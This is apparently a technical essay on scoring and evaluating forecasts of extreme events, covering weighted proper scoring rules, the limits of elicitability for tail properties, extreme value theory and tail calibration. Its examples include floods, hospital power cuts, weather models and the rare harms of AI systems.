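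The ordinary log score ranks a forecaster who overlooks major floods above one who gets ordinary days wrong. The censored score reverses this ranking, as people living behind a flood wall would want. However, the conditional score gives a perfect mark to a forecaster who underestimates the chance of a flood tenfold, and the threshold-weighted CRPS barely penalises a hundredfold error about the worst floods.

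Censoring removes penalties for errors in the bulk, but it does not increase the penalty in the tail. A thousandfold underestimate of a 1-in-a-million disaster still produces a regret of only 0.0000059 nats. However, a large regret can no longer be mistaken for unpredictability in the data, because the entropy of whether such a disaster happens is only about 0.000015 nats, far below that of a language model's whole test data. Estimating the regret still requires a test set in which the disaster sometimes happens.

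### Later designs

The conditional score doesn't depend on the probability that a forecast assigns to the region of interest. Holzmann and Klar later corrected this in a general way. They apply any proper score to the forecast's distribution within the region, then add a strictly proper score for the probability of landing there. Using the log score for both parts gives the censored likelihood score.

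De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, censor the forecast by merging all outcomes outside the region into one, then apply the original score. This also fixes a defect of the threshold-weighted CRPS when the region has two ends. If a doctor cares about blood sugar within a certain band, the threshold-weighted CRPS also depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between values above and below the band, which doesn't affect a censored score.

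Another variant of the CRPS weights quantiles of the forecast, such as its top 5 per cent, instead of fixed levels of the outcome. Each forecast then determines the region on which it is tested, so a forecaster who expects no storms is tested on a region that contains none. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) prefers fixed thresholds for this reason.

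#### Harm from several moderate events

A single threshold also misses harm that builds up from moderate events. Allen and colleagues give the example of moderate rain on consecutive days, which can cause a flood although no single day is extreme. They extended the substitution trick to several variables with scores of the form

S(P, y) = E ρ(v(X), v(y)) − ½ E ρ(v(X), v(X′)).

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast P, and ρ is a measure of distance. The function v leaves outcomes in the dangerous region unchanged and moves all others to a single point. The region can be any set of combinations of values, such as those where total rainfall over three days exceeds some limit. If ρ is Euclidean distance, the score is a threshold-weighted version of the energy score, which generalises the CRPS to several variables. Other choices of ρ make the score more sensitive to how the variables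 move together.

They tested these scores on pairs of variables, with one forecast that was accurate when both were high and another that was accurate when both were low. With 100 observations per test, the unweighted scores could not separate the forecasts. The weighted scores usually favoured the one that was accurate at high values when the region of interest required both variables to exceed a high threshold. When the region depended on the sum of the two variables, a choice of v that moved each ordinary outcome to the nearest point on the region's boundary did hardly better than no weighting, because the moved outcomes still differed from one another along the boundary and those irrelevant differences dominated the score.

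#### Places with different scales

Developers often average scores over many places or tasks. The threshold-weighted CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so the same relative error counts twice as much where extremes are twice as large. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that this can be a mistake when infrastructure has adapted to local conditions, since a town with small floods needs accurate forecasts as much as a town with large ones. Their rescaled score, written as a penalty, is

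swCRPS(P, y) = E|v(X) − v(y)| / E|v(X) − v(X′)| + ½ ln E|v(X) − v(X′)|.

The division removes the units. Division alone would let forecasters reduce their penalty by exaggerating the spread of their forecasts, and the logarithm prevents that. In a simulation with two locations, one with twice the scale of the other, the original score was more sensitive to errors at the larger-scale location, while the rescaled score treated errors at the two about equally. (The censored likelihood score already has this property in the tail.) Rescaling makes sense only if relative errors matter more than absolute ones. If damage depends on the absolute size of the event, rescaling discards useful information.

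#### Thresholds that rise with the data

Another problem with a fixed threshold is that it covers only one part of the distribution, and the tail may behave differently further out. In particular, it does not tie the score to the shape parameter ξ, which describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding x times a high threshold falls roughly as x to the power −1/ξ. Theorists have proved that no proper score on full forecasts can reliably separate different values of ξ.

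Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the problem by scoring something else. They sort the observations, take the k largest and divide each by the next largest, Y₀. They then score the ratios against a Pareto distribution, which has exactly the power-law tail above. As the dataset grows, k becomes a smaller share of it, so the threshold Y₀ moves further into the tail. For a ratio r, the log score of a candidate ξ is

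ln ξ + (1 + 1/ξ) ln r.

Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives the best-scoring value:

ξ̂ = (1/k) Σ ln(Yᵢ/Y₀).

This is the Hill estimator, a classical way of measuring heavy tails.

The method needs a lot of data. In simulations with a true ξ of 1, the candidate values were 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.5. With 1,000 observations, the correct value did not reliably score best. With 100,000 observations from the Fréchet, a common heavy-tailed distribution, it scored best in all 100 simulations. With data from the Burr, another common heavy-tailed distribution, it scored best consistently only when k was a small share of the data. The theory also assumes a heavy tail and independent observations from a single distribution. The method scores only ratios, so it does not assess how often outcomes cross the threshold. A complete test would have to check that separately.

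The two researchers also applied it to 1,340 American car-injury claims, where ξ values of 0.8 and 1 tied for first place. The difference matters to an insurer because the expected claim is finite if ξ is 0.8 and infinite if it is 1.

#### Training on the tail

Developers can also use these rules as training losses. No model fits every part of a distribution perfectly, and the loss helps determine where it makes its errors. But a model trained only on a threshold-weighted score could forecast anything below the threshold without penalty. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore combines the weighted score with the ordinary CRPS and uses a parameter to set the emphasis on the tail. The combination is strictly proper whenever the CRPS is, so only the true distribution attains the lowest expected loss.

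### The Neyman–Pearson objection

There is a serious argument that weighting is unnecessary. Suppose that one of two forecasts is exactly true and an evaluator must decide which from n observations. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best possible test. Among all tests with the same chance of wrongly rejecting one forecast when it is true, the likelihood ratio test has the highest chance of rejecting it when it is false. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

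Σ ln f₁(yᵢ) − Σ ln f₀(yᵢ),

which is the difference between the two forecasts' total log scores. The ordinary log score is therefore already close to the best evidence available, and a weighted score throws some of it away.

Lerch and colleagues checked this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the mean difference in score by its standard error. The true distribution was normal, and the false forecast was a heavier-tailed Student t distribution with the same mean and variance. With thresholds far into the tail, tests using the unweighted log score detected the false forecast much more often than tests using weighted scores.

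The unweighted score did well because the two distributions also differ in the middle. Ordinary observations therefore help to show which distribution is true, and the true distribution also has the right tail. This inference is sound if one candidate is correct everywhere, but neither of two neural networks can be expected to be. A network that is better on common cases can easily be worse on rare ones, as with the FourCastNet versions trained without strong storms.

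Weighted scores can also rank the wrong forecast first when tail data are scarce. If the threshold is above every observation, the censored score is −ln(1 − W) for each one, so the forecast that gives the tail less probability always scores better. It also scores better on the threshold-weighted CRPS, and the conditional score is zero for every forecast. In the river example, there is a 35 per cent chance of ten days without a flood. Over those ten days, the true forecast has a mean censored score of 0.105, while the forecast that makes floods ten times too rare has a better score of 0.010.

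Lerch and colleagues found the same bias in experiments with 100 observations and two imperfect forecasts. In one experiment, the true distribution had a heavy tail. The better forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the worse one was the normal distribution alone. As the threshold rose, the weighted scores picked the better forecast less often, and the censored score and the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly picked the normal one. In another experiment, the true distribution was normal, and the forecasts were the mixture, which was again the better one, and the heavy-tailed distribution. The same two scores picked the mixture more often as the threshold rose, but Lerch and colleagues suspect that this was only because it had the lighter tail.

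### When weighting helped

Holzmann and Klar reply that the objection is about finding the forecast that is true everywhere. For an evaluator who cares only about region A, a forecast that is accurate on A and poor elsewhere is as useful as one that is accurate everywhere. The evaluator then has to choose between two families of distributions, each of which fixes the density on A and leaves its form elsewhere open. For this problem, they proved that the censored likelihood score gives a more powerful test than any other score that depends only on the forecast within A, and that its test has the best worst-case power of all tests. De Punder and colleagues went further by generalising the Neyman–Pearson lemma, on which the objection rests, to show that the censored likelihood ratio test is uniformly most powerful when only the tail matters.

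Holzmann and Klar simulated data from a normal distribution and compared two forecasts, one with a left tail that was too heavy and the other with a right tail that was too heavy by the same amount. Unweighted scores could not distinguish the two, and favoured the forecast with the correct right tail in only about 2.5 per cent of tests, the rate expected by chance. Scores with weight on the right tail favoured that forecast much more often, although the conditional score lost this ability at very high thresholds, where few observations remained.

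This is good evidence that weighted scores can detect tail differences that an average misses, but weaker evidence that they can detect dangerous tails. The correct tail was the lighter one in these simulations, as it was in the tests by Allen and colleagues, and when data are scarce, high thresholds favour lighter tails whether or not they are correct. The most important mistake for safety is choosing a light tail when the true one is heavy, and weighted scores failed in the experiment where Lerch and colleagues made the true tail heavy.

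Holzmann and Klar also compared two models on real data, Deutsche Bank's daily share returns, where the true distribution is unknown. One model allowed the distribution of shocks to be lopsided and the other kept it symmetric. The log score showed no significant difference between them, with a test statistic of −0.39 (values beyond about 2 in either direction are significant by convention). The censored score favoured the lopsided model for losses of more than 1 per cent, with a statistic of 2.38, and leaned towards the symmetric model for gains. It therefore revealed a difference in how the models handled losses that had cancelled out in the average. But 30 per cent of days fell in that loss region, so the result concerns losses far more common than a crash.

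### Choosing the weight

The formulas do not specify the weight, and choosing it involves a judgement about harm. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compares an AI weather model with a physics-based one, describes the weight as emphasis on a range of decision thresholds, the levels at which a forecast might change what someone does. A sharp cut-off implies that water one centimetre below the wall does not matter. Lerch and colleagues also use a weight that rises smoothly, which avoids this problem. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that the users of a forecast should ideally choose the weight, because forecasters can have reasons to exaggerate. A developer who chose the weight after seeing the results could also pick a region where its own model happened to score best.

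The threshold-weighted CRPS can have an exact connection with harm. Allen and colleagues' result, which holds for any weight w, is that the weighted score equals the ordinary CRPS of v(Y), where v adds up the weight from some starting level to the outcome. If w(z) is the extra damage in dollars from each further unit of severity, v(Y) is the total damage, and the score measures how well a model forecasts it.

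Suppose a minor flood on the river costs $1 million and a major one $100 million. In millions of dollars, the forecaster who almost rules out major floods then has a regret of 99 × 0.0099², or about 0.0097. The forecaster who underestimates the probability of both minor and major floods has a regret of 0.09² + 99 × 0.009², or about 0.0161. If a major flood costs $1 billion instead, the regrets are 0.098 and 0.089, so the order reverses. The regrets are equal when a major flood costs about $477 million. Two evaluators with the same data could therefore rank the same forecasts differently if they disagree about the cost of a major flood.

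Even with the full damage in the weight, the score is not proportional to misjudged harm, because the CRPS squares errors in probability. If the chemical company underestimates the probability of either the billion-dollar explosion or the million-dollar leak by a factor of a thousand, it misses $999 of expected loss per batch. Yet the damage-weighted regret is about a dollar per batch for the leak and a tenth of a cent for the explosion.

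## Why every proper scoring rule can miss a wrong tail

A forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution, however a developer weights the proper scoring rule. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues proved this for the CRPS and its weighted versions in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019). Brehmer and Strokorb then proved it for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019).

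### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns how tails behave in the limit. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if it allows larger outcomes. If both have the same upper limit (which may be infinity), one has the lighter tail if its chance of exceeding a threshold, divided by the other's, goes to zero as the threshold approaches that limit. If this ratio instead approaches a positive, finite number, the distributions are tail equivalent. Tail equivalence is a loose standard, since a forecast that gives every extreme event a thousandth of its true probability is still tail equivalent to the truth.

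Let G be the true distribution and S a proper scoring rule. Suppose that G belongs to a class of distributions that contains every mixture of its members, and that all expected scores within the class are finite. If any member has a heavier tail than G, then for every ε above zero the class contains a forecast P that is not tail equivalent to G and has

S(P, G) − S(G, G) ≤ ε.

To prove this, take a member F with a heavier tail than G and mix a small share λ of it into the truth, so that P = (1 − λ)G + λF. Now imagine a world where outcomes follow P. In that world no forecast has a better expected score than P, so

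(1 − λ)S(P, G) + λS(P, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F).

The left side is the expected score of P in that world, and the right side is that of G. Because S is proper, S(P, F) is also at least S(F, F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(P, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) · [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the regret shrinks to zero as λ does. But the ratio of P's exceedance probability to G's is (1 − λ) plus λ times the ratio of F's to G's. For any λ above zero, this grows without limit as the threshold rises.

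For example, suppose the lengths of power cuts at a hospital follow an exponential distribution, G, with a mean of one hour. The chance that a cut lasts more than x hours is then e^(−x). Let F be a distribution with density 2/(1 + x)³. Its mean is also one hour, but its chance of exceeding x hours is 1/(1 + x)², a power law with a shape parameter ξ of 1/2. A forecaster who predicts a mixture of 99.9 per cent G and 0.1 per cent F gets the shape parameter wrong and overestimates the chance of a cut longer than 30 hours by a factor of 11 million. Yet the regret under the log score is about 0.000004 nats.

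### Tails that are too light

That forecaster is too cautious, whereas people in safety usually worry about a forecast whose tail is too light. The theorem does not cover that second case, because its proof adds the heavy tail to the forecast rather than to the true distribution. A similar argument does give a bound for it.

Let the truth be Q = (1 − λ)G + λF and let the forecast be G. The regret is

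S(G, Q) − S(Q, Q) = (1 − λ)[S(G, G) − S(Q, G)] + λ[S(G, F) − S(Q, F)].

Because S is proper, the first bracket cannot be positive, and S(Q, F) is at least S(F, F). Therefore

regret ≤ λ[S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

In the hospital example, one power cut in 1,000 now does come from F, and the forecaster leaves F out. Under the log score, S(G, F) is the mean length of a cut under F, which is 1, and S(F, F) is 3/2 − ln 2, or about 0.807. The regret is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.193, which is below 0.0002 nats, and its actual value is about 0.000056. If the hospital's generator has fuel for 30 hours, it will run out in about one power cut in a million, but under the forecast the chance is one in 10 trillion.

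The CRPS is even less sensitive here. Its regret is the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, summed over all levels, so swapping forecast and truth does not change it. In this example it is 0.000000026 hours. The threshold-weighted CRPS sums the same squared gaps over a shorter range, so its regret is smaller still.

The bound gives no information when S(G, F) is infinite. Suppose F has density 1/(1 + x)² instead, so that its mean is infinite. Apart from a constant, the log score of the exponential forecast is the length of the cut, so the forecast's expected score and regret are infinite even if only one cut in 1,000 comes from F. With unlimited data, the log score would show that this forecast is wrong.

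A finite test may miss the error. Among 10,000 power cuts, about ten come from F, and the longest of those has a median length of about 13 hours. On a cut of that length, the exponential forecast scores about 1.4 nats worse than the true one, which adds 0.00014 nats to the average. A single cut would have to last about 65 hours to add 0.005 nats, the margin for a new record in Parameter Golf, and the test has about a 14 per cent chance of including one that long. Most tests of this size would therefore miss the error, even though the regret is infinite.

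### How far out the wrong tail begins

*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) disputes that the theorem has conclusive practical implications. Taillardat and colleagues put no limit on where their altered tail begins, so it might lie beyond anything observable. Statisticians also routinely use proper scores to fit extremes. The paper reports a test of such fitting on 1,000 samples from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one with ξ = 0.5. When everything except ξ was known, fitting with either the CRPS or its threshold-weighted version gave the right value. When the centre of the normal part was also unknown, the CRPS could no longer identify ξ, but the weighted score still gave a fairly precise estimate.

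The theorem does not specify any distances, as the objection says, but the hospital example does. The exponential forecast is right to within a factor of about two for cuts of up to 12 hours, and one cut in 83,000 lasts longer than that. At 30 hours, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 11 million. One-in-a-million events are rare for a hospital, but they could happen daily in a widely used AI service.

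The successful fits also relied on common outcomes to estimate the tail, which worked because ξ controlled the whole heavy-tailed component in the simulation. As with the Neyman–Pearson argument, this link between common outcomes and the tail may not hold for a neural network.

### Tail properties that no score can elicit

A forecaster could instead report only the tail property of interest and be scored on it. A property is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected value exactly when the report equals the property's true value. Squared error elicits the mean. No scoring function elicits the variance by itself, but the variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and both means are elicitable. Its elicitation complexity, the number of elicitable quantities needed to calculate it, is therefore two.

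Brehmer and Strokorb show that many tail properties belong to a class they call max-functionals. A property T is a max-functional if, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1,

T((1 − λ)F₀ + λF₁) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)).

The upper endpoint, the largest outcome that can occur, is a max-functional. If all but one in a billion of the vehicles crossing a bridge are cars of up to 3 tonnes, and the rest are 40-tonne lorries, the endpoint is 40 tonnes. Among power-law tails, the shape parameter is also a max-functional, because the heaviest component eventually dominates, however small its share. The coefficient of tail dependence is another. It describes how strongly extremes of two quantities tend to occur together, for example when two safeguards fail. Any number that ranks distributions by the heaviness of their tails is a max-functional.

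No scoring function can elicit a max-functional unless the functional has the same value for every distribution. Suppose a scoring function could elicit the endpoint on the bridge. A report of 3 tonnes would need a better expected score than a report of 40 if all the traffic were cars, and a worse one if it were all lorries. As the share of lorries rises from zero to one, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly, so the scores are equal at some share in between. But the endpoint at that share is 40 tonnes, so a report of 40 should score strictly better, which is a contradiction.

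Asking the forecaster for more numbers does not help. Means, quantiles and similar quantities change gradually as the share of lorries grows, but the endpoint jumps from 3 to 40 as soon as there are any lorries. Brehmer and Strokorb used this difference to prove that the endpoint and the shape parameter have infinite elicitation complexity, which means that no finite list of elicitable quantities determines them. Their proof assumes that each quantity on the list is elicitable by itself and changes continuously as distributions mix. Some such condition is necessary, because otherwise a forecaster could encode a list of numbers in the digits of one number.

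The second part of the theorem covers full forecast distributions, which do determine their own endpoint and shape parameter. If the class contains any F for which the max-functional T is larger than for the truth, it also contains forecasts with that same wrong value of T and arbitrarily small regret. The proof uses the same mixture as before. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which uses proper scores to evaluate AI models that predict from tabular data, cites the theorem in its discussion of limitations and warns that small differences in expected score need not imply similar tails.

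### Using many scores at once

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that an evaluator can miss a wrong tail even after applying a collection of scores and looking at the largest regret. An evaluator might use several scores because a forecast that does well on one may do badly on another.

Suppose a collection works as intended. When G is true, every forecast with a heavier tail than G has a regret of at least some fixed ε on at least one of the scores. This must include the mixtures from the proof of the theorem, even when λ is tiny. By the inequality in that proof, some score in the collection must then have

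S(G, H) − S(H, H) ≥ ε(1 − λ)/λ,

where H is the heavier-tailed distribution in the mixture. The right side has no upper limit as λ shrinks. So if H were the truth, the largest regret of forecasting G would be infinite.

A simple example is the collection of scores formed by multiplying the CRPS by 1, 2, 3 and so on. The largest regret across these scores is infinite for every forecast except the true one. The collection therefore detects any wrong tail, but gives a nearly perfect forecast the same result as a terrible one. Allen, Koh and colleagues describe this outcome as "all or nothing". They see no gain in using proper scores this way, because people mainly use them to rank imperfect forecasts.

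### Questions with a fixed level

These results are about the limit of the tail, and a decision may not depend on that limit. The hospital needs to know how much fuel to store, not the value of ξ. Brehmer and Strokorb themselves note that people often want a tail property only as a step towards a high quantile or an average loss in the tail, which are easier to elicit. Knowing ξ would not be enough either, because forecasts with the same ξ can behave differently at finite thresholds. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger note that a score based only on the limiting tail cannot distinguish such forecasts.

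A fixed quantile is elicitable through the pinball loss, which *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) generalises to levels that vary with the outcome. For a reported quantile x at level α and an outcome y, the loss is

α · max(y − x, 0) + (1 − α) · max(x − y, 0).

At level α = 0.999, the penalty for an hour of underestimation is 999 times the penalty for an hour of overestimation. For each hour the report is raised, the expected penalty changes in two ways. It rises by (1 − α) times the chance that the outcome is below the report, and falls by α times the chance that the outcome is above the report. These changes balance when the chance of an outcome below the report is α, so the best report is the α-quantile.

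Quantiles ignore how bad things get beyond them. Expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, does not. It is not elicitable by itself, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that it is jointly elicitable with the quantile where those worst cases begin. They require that the mean is finite and that the quantile is unique. For positive losses, one score from their family is

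S(v, e, y) = (1/e) · [v + max(y − v, 0)/a] + ln e,

where a is the share of worst cases, v the reported quantile and e the reported shortfall. The expected value of the square bracket is lowest when v is the true quantile, and that lowest value is the true expected shortfall, m. What remains is m/e + ln e, which is lowest when e = m. Since the score needs both numbers, a developer who predicts only the shortfall cannot have that prediction compared with another. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) draws attention to this restriction.

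The table compares the hospital's exponential forecast with the truth, in which one cut in 1,000 comes from the heavy-tailed distribution with ξ = 1/2. All values are in hours.

| Share of worst cases | Quantile, forecast | Quantile, truth | Expected shortfall, forecast | Expected shortfall, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 20.3 |
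| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 30.6 | 14.8 | 62.2 |

The exponential forecast has the wrong shape parameter, but it is good enough if the hospital plans for the worst power cut in 1,000. If the hospital plans for the worst in a million, the forecast would leave it with less than half the fuel it needs. The forecast's expected shortfall becomes inaccurate at less extreme levels than its quantile does, because expected shortfall includes all the cuts longer than the quantile.

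Elicitability guarantees that the true value has the best expected score, but not that a feasible test will find that value. At the one-in-a-million level, reporting 13.8 hours instead of 30.6 raises the expected pinball loss by only about 0.00002 hours, and the evidence for that difference comes from cuts so rare that a test would need millions of cases. Brehmer and Strokorb add that some scores vary so much from sample to sample that practical datasets may be too small to compare forecasts.

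#### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasters have tested models at fixed thresholds far into the tail. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares four AI models with the leading physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. For each place and month, it starts from the record value for 1979 to 2021 and moves the threshold beyond it in steps scaled to local variability. It scores every forecast at each threshold, whether or not the record fell, with the Brier score and a threshold-weighted CRPS.

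The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every threshold and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the thresholds rose, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, the advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer lead times. This weakens the case that AI models cannot forecast beyond their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even an ideal forecast of the average would underestimate events selected because they turned out to be extreme, so the growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found on record-breaking weather don't prove that the models failed to extrapolate.

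However, a better score did not always mean the probabilities were right. Some models with better tail scores still gave records too much or too little probability overall, and some of the improvements came mainly from cases where no record was broken. A hospital that used such a model to plan for heatwaves could still prepare for too few, despite the model's better score.

#### Which safety questions have this form

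Many questions about AI systems can be asked at a fixed level. The Brier and log scores both elicit the probability that an assistant produces an output that a particular detector flags as catastrophic. The loss that an automated trading agent exceeds on one day in 10,000 is a quantile, and the average loss on those days is an expected shortfall. A developer can also ask for the probability that an AI agent's mistake costs more than $1 billion, as long as they fix that amount in advance.

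No finite set of scores on single numbers can elicit the upper endpoint of a system's harm distribution, which is the worst harm it could ever do. Scores also can't elicit whether expected harm is finite, because mixing in even a trillionth part of a distribution with an infinite mean makes the whole mean infinite. Developers who need these answers have to get them another way, for example by capping how much a trading agent can lose.

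## Extreme-value diagnostics and tail calibration

No score can recover the limiting shape of a tail, so statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate it from the largest observations alone. Engineers use the same theory to plan for floods larger than any on record.

### From maxima to exceedances

The theory began with the largest value in a set. Take the hospital's exponential power cuts, which last one hour on average. The longest of n independent cuts lasts at most y hours only if every cut does, which has probability (1 − e^(−y))ⁿ. At y = ln n + x, this becomes

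(1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows.

The longest cut therefore grows roughly as ln n, while its spread around that value settles into a fixed curve.

Something similar happens for most familiar distributions. If the maximum of n independent values settles into any curve after shifting and rescaling (other than a single point), that curve is a generalised extreme value distribution:

P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

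Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(y − μ)/σ)), as in the hospital example.

Keeping only each year's maximum wastes data, because a year with three great floods contributes just one. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, describe how statisticians turned in the early 1970s to exceedances, the amounts by which outcomes pass a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the excess X over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

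P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ is zero. The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the formula for maxima.

If ξ is negative, no outcome can exceed u − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and a power cut that has already lasted ten hours should continue, on average, for as long as one that has just begun. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and the longer a cut has lasted, the longer it should continue. The mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. The heavy-tailed power cuts used earlier to test the hospital's forecast have a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/2 and σ = 1/2.

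### Fitting a tail

Belzile and Davison illustrate the steps with rainfall in Padova, Italy. Their data are the 3,311 days with more than 2 millimetres of rain in July, August and September from 1878 to 2016.

The analyst first chooses a threshold. A threshold of 13.6 millimetres leaves 663 days, many of them ordinary wet days that may not follow the Pareto curve. Raising it to 65.5 millimetres leaves 17 days, too few for a precise estimate. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance.

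Many methods for choosing rely on threshold stability, a property that *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) sets out. Suppose excesses over u follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess over a higher threshold v is more than x is then

(1 + ξ(v − u + x)/σ)^(−1/ξ) / (1 + ξ(v − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξx/σ_v)^(−1/ξ),

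where σ_v = σ + ξ(v − u). Excesses over v therefore follow the same kind of curve with the same ξ, and only the scale changes.

The mean excess over v is σ_v/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, so a graph of the mean excess against v should be a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for power cuts with exponential durations. For the heavy-tailed cuts, the mean excess is 1 + v, so a cut that has lasted ten hours should last another eleven on average. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) recommends choosing the lowest threshold above which the graph looks straight, which requires subjective judgement. The graph for Padova seems to straighten only near 50 millimetres, a threshold that fewer than 40 days exceed, but an automated version of the method chose the lowest threshold available.

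A parameter stability plot shows the estimate of ξ and its confidence interval at each threshold. The analyst looks for a threshold above which the estimates stay level. But neighbouring estimates share most of their data, and level estimates do not guarantee that the curve fits the data.

The Hill estimator, the average of ln(Yᵢ/Y₀) over the k largest values, works only for positive ξ. Its standard error is about ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for a maximum likelihood fit of the Pareto curve. This precision can be misleading, because every logarithm in the average is positive and so the estimate is positive even when the tail is light. For the power cuts with exponentially distributed durations, the longest 1 per cent would give a Hill estimate of about 0.18, although ξ is zero. Adding a constant to every observation also changes the estimate. Analysts look for a level stretch in a Hill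 plot, which shows the estimate for each k, but the line is often too jagged for one to be obvious.

The analyst then checks the fit with a quantile–quantile plot, which compares the observed excesses with those the fitted curve predicts. Points that leave the diagonal at the top indicate a poor fit to the largest events. The Anderson–Darling test measures the gap between the observed and fitted distributions, giving extra weight to both ends, and converts it into a p-value. A small p-value is evidence against the curve, but with few excesses even a badly wrong curve can produce a large p-value.

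The usual goal is a return level. The 100-year level is the value that a year's maximum has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding. For single outcomes, let ζ be the share that exceeds u. The value that one outcome in m exceeds is the solution of ζ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = 1/m, which is

x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(mζ)^ξ − 1].

Small errors in ξ have large effects on the extrapolation. About 5 per cent of the exponential power cuts last more than 3 hours. With the threshold at 3 hours and a scale of one hour, the extrapolation to one cut in a million is as follows:

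| Shape parameter ξ | Length that one cut in a million exceeds (hours) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 41.5 |

For Padova, methods that fit the generalised Pareto curve estimated the 100-year rainfall at between 108 and 125 millimetres, even though their thresholds ranged from 13.6 to 53.1. Methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest estimate cannot be right, because 45 of the recorded days had more than 48 millimetres.

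Belzile and Davison doubt that a correct threshold usually exists, because the bulk of a distribution gradually becomes its tail. In their simulations, no method did best for every distribution. The agreement among the Pareto fits is reassuring, but a 100-year level lies within the range of a 139-summer record. A developer who has run 10,000 tests and expects a billion uses has to extrapolate to events 100,000 times rarer than any the tests could be expected to include.

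### Beyond the data

*An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* calls threshold stability the basis for extrapolating past the record. The analyst assumes that the ξ estimated from moderately extreme events also holds where there are no observations to check it. This can fail even for normal data. The normal distribution's limiting ξ is zero, but convergence is so slow that, as Belzile and Davison note, fits give a negative ξ in practice, which implies a maximum possible value that the normal distribution does not have.

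In June 2021, a heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of North America. *Explaining the unexplainable* (Zhang, Risser and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that fitted extreme value distributions to temperatures from earlier years. The estimated upper limits were below the temperatures reached in 2021, so the fitted distributions gave the heatwave a probability of zero. Weather centres had still made good forecasts of it several days ahead, using the physics of the atmosphere.

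Zhang, Risser and colleagues argue that the statistical failure came largely from ignoring dependence between places. One of the studies had treated each weather station separately, although a single heatwave affects many stations. Zhang, Risser and colleagues used data from 438 stations from 1950 to 2020 to fit a model that allowed for shared heatwaves, greenhouse gases, drought and other influences. Its median estimates of the upper limits exceeded more than 96 per cent of the 2021 station temperatures. This is a large improvement, but they designed the model after the heatwave, knowing what earlier models had missed.

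Extrapolation also fails when the data lack the kind of event that causes the worst outcomes. In the earlier hospital example, one power cut in 1,000 comes from the heavy-tailed distribution. Among 10,000 recorded cuts, about 500 last more than 3 hours, but on average fewer than one of those comes from the heavy-tailed distribution. An analyst who fits the 500 excesses will probably get a good fit, with an estimate of ξ close to zero and a standard error of about 0.045. The estimated one-in-a-million cut is then about 13.8 hours, while the true figure is 30.6 hours. Raising ξ to the top of its 95 per cent confidence interval, with the scale unchanged, increases the estimate only to about 21 hours.

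No choice of threshold would fix this analysis, because the record contains almost no information about the cuts that matter. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a missing component of this kind also biases extrapolated forecasts of AI failures towards underestimates.

### Tail calibration

A developer who already has a forecasting model can instead check its predicted tail against actual outcomes. Allen, Koh and colleagues call a forecast "tail calibrated" if it passes checks on both occurrence and severity as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome.

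The occurrence ratio is

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)],

where F(t) is the forecast probability of an outcome up to t. To estimate it, the developer divides the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio of 2 means that extreme outcomes happen twice as often as the forecasts imply. For tail calibration, the ratio must approach one.

The severity check uses only the outcomes above t. For each of them, the developer calculates

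Z = (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

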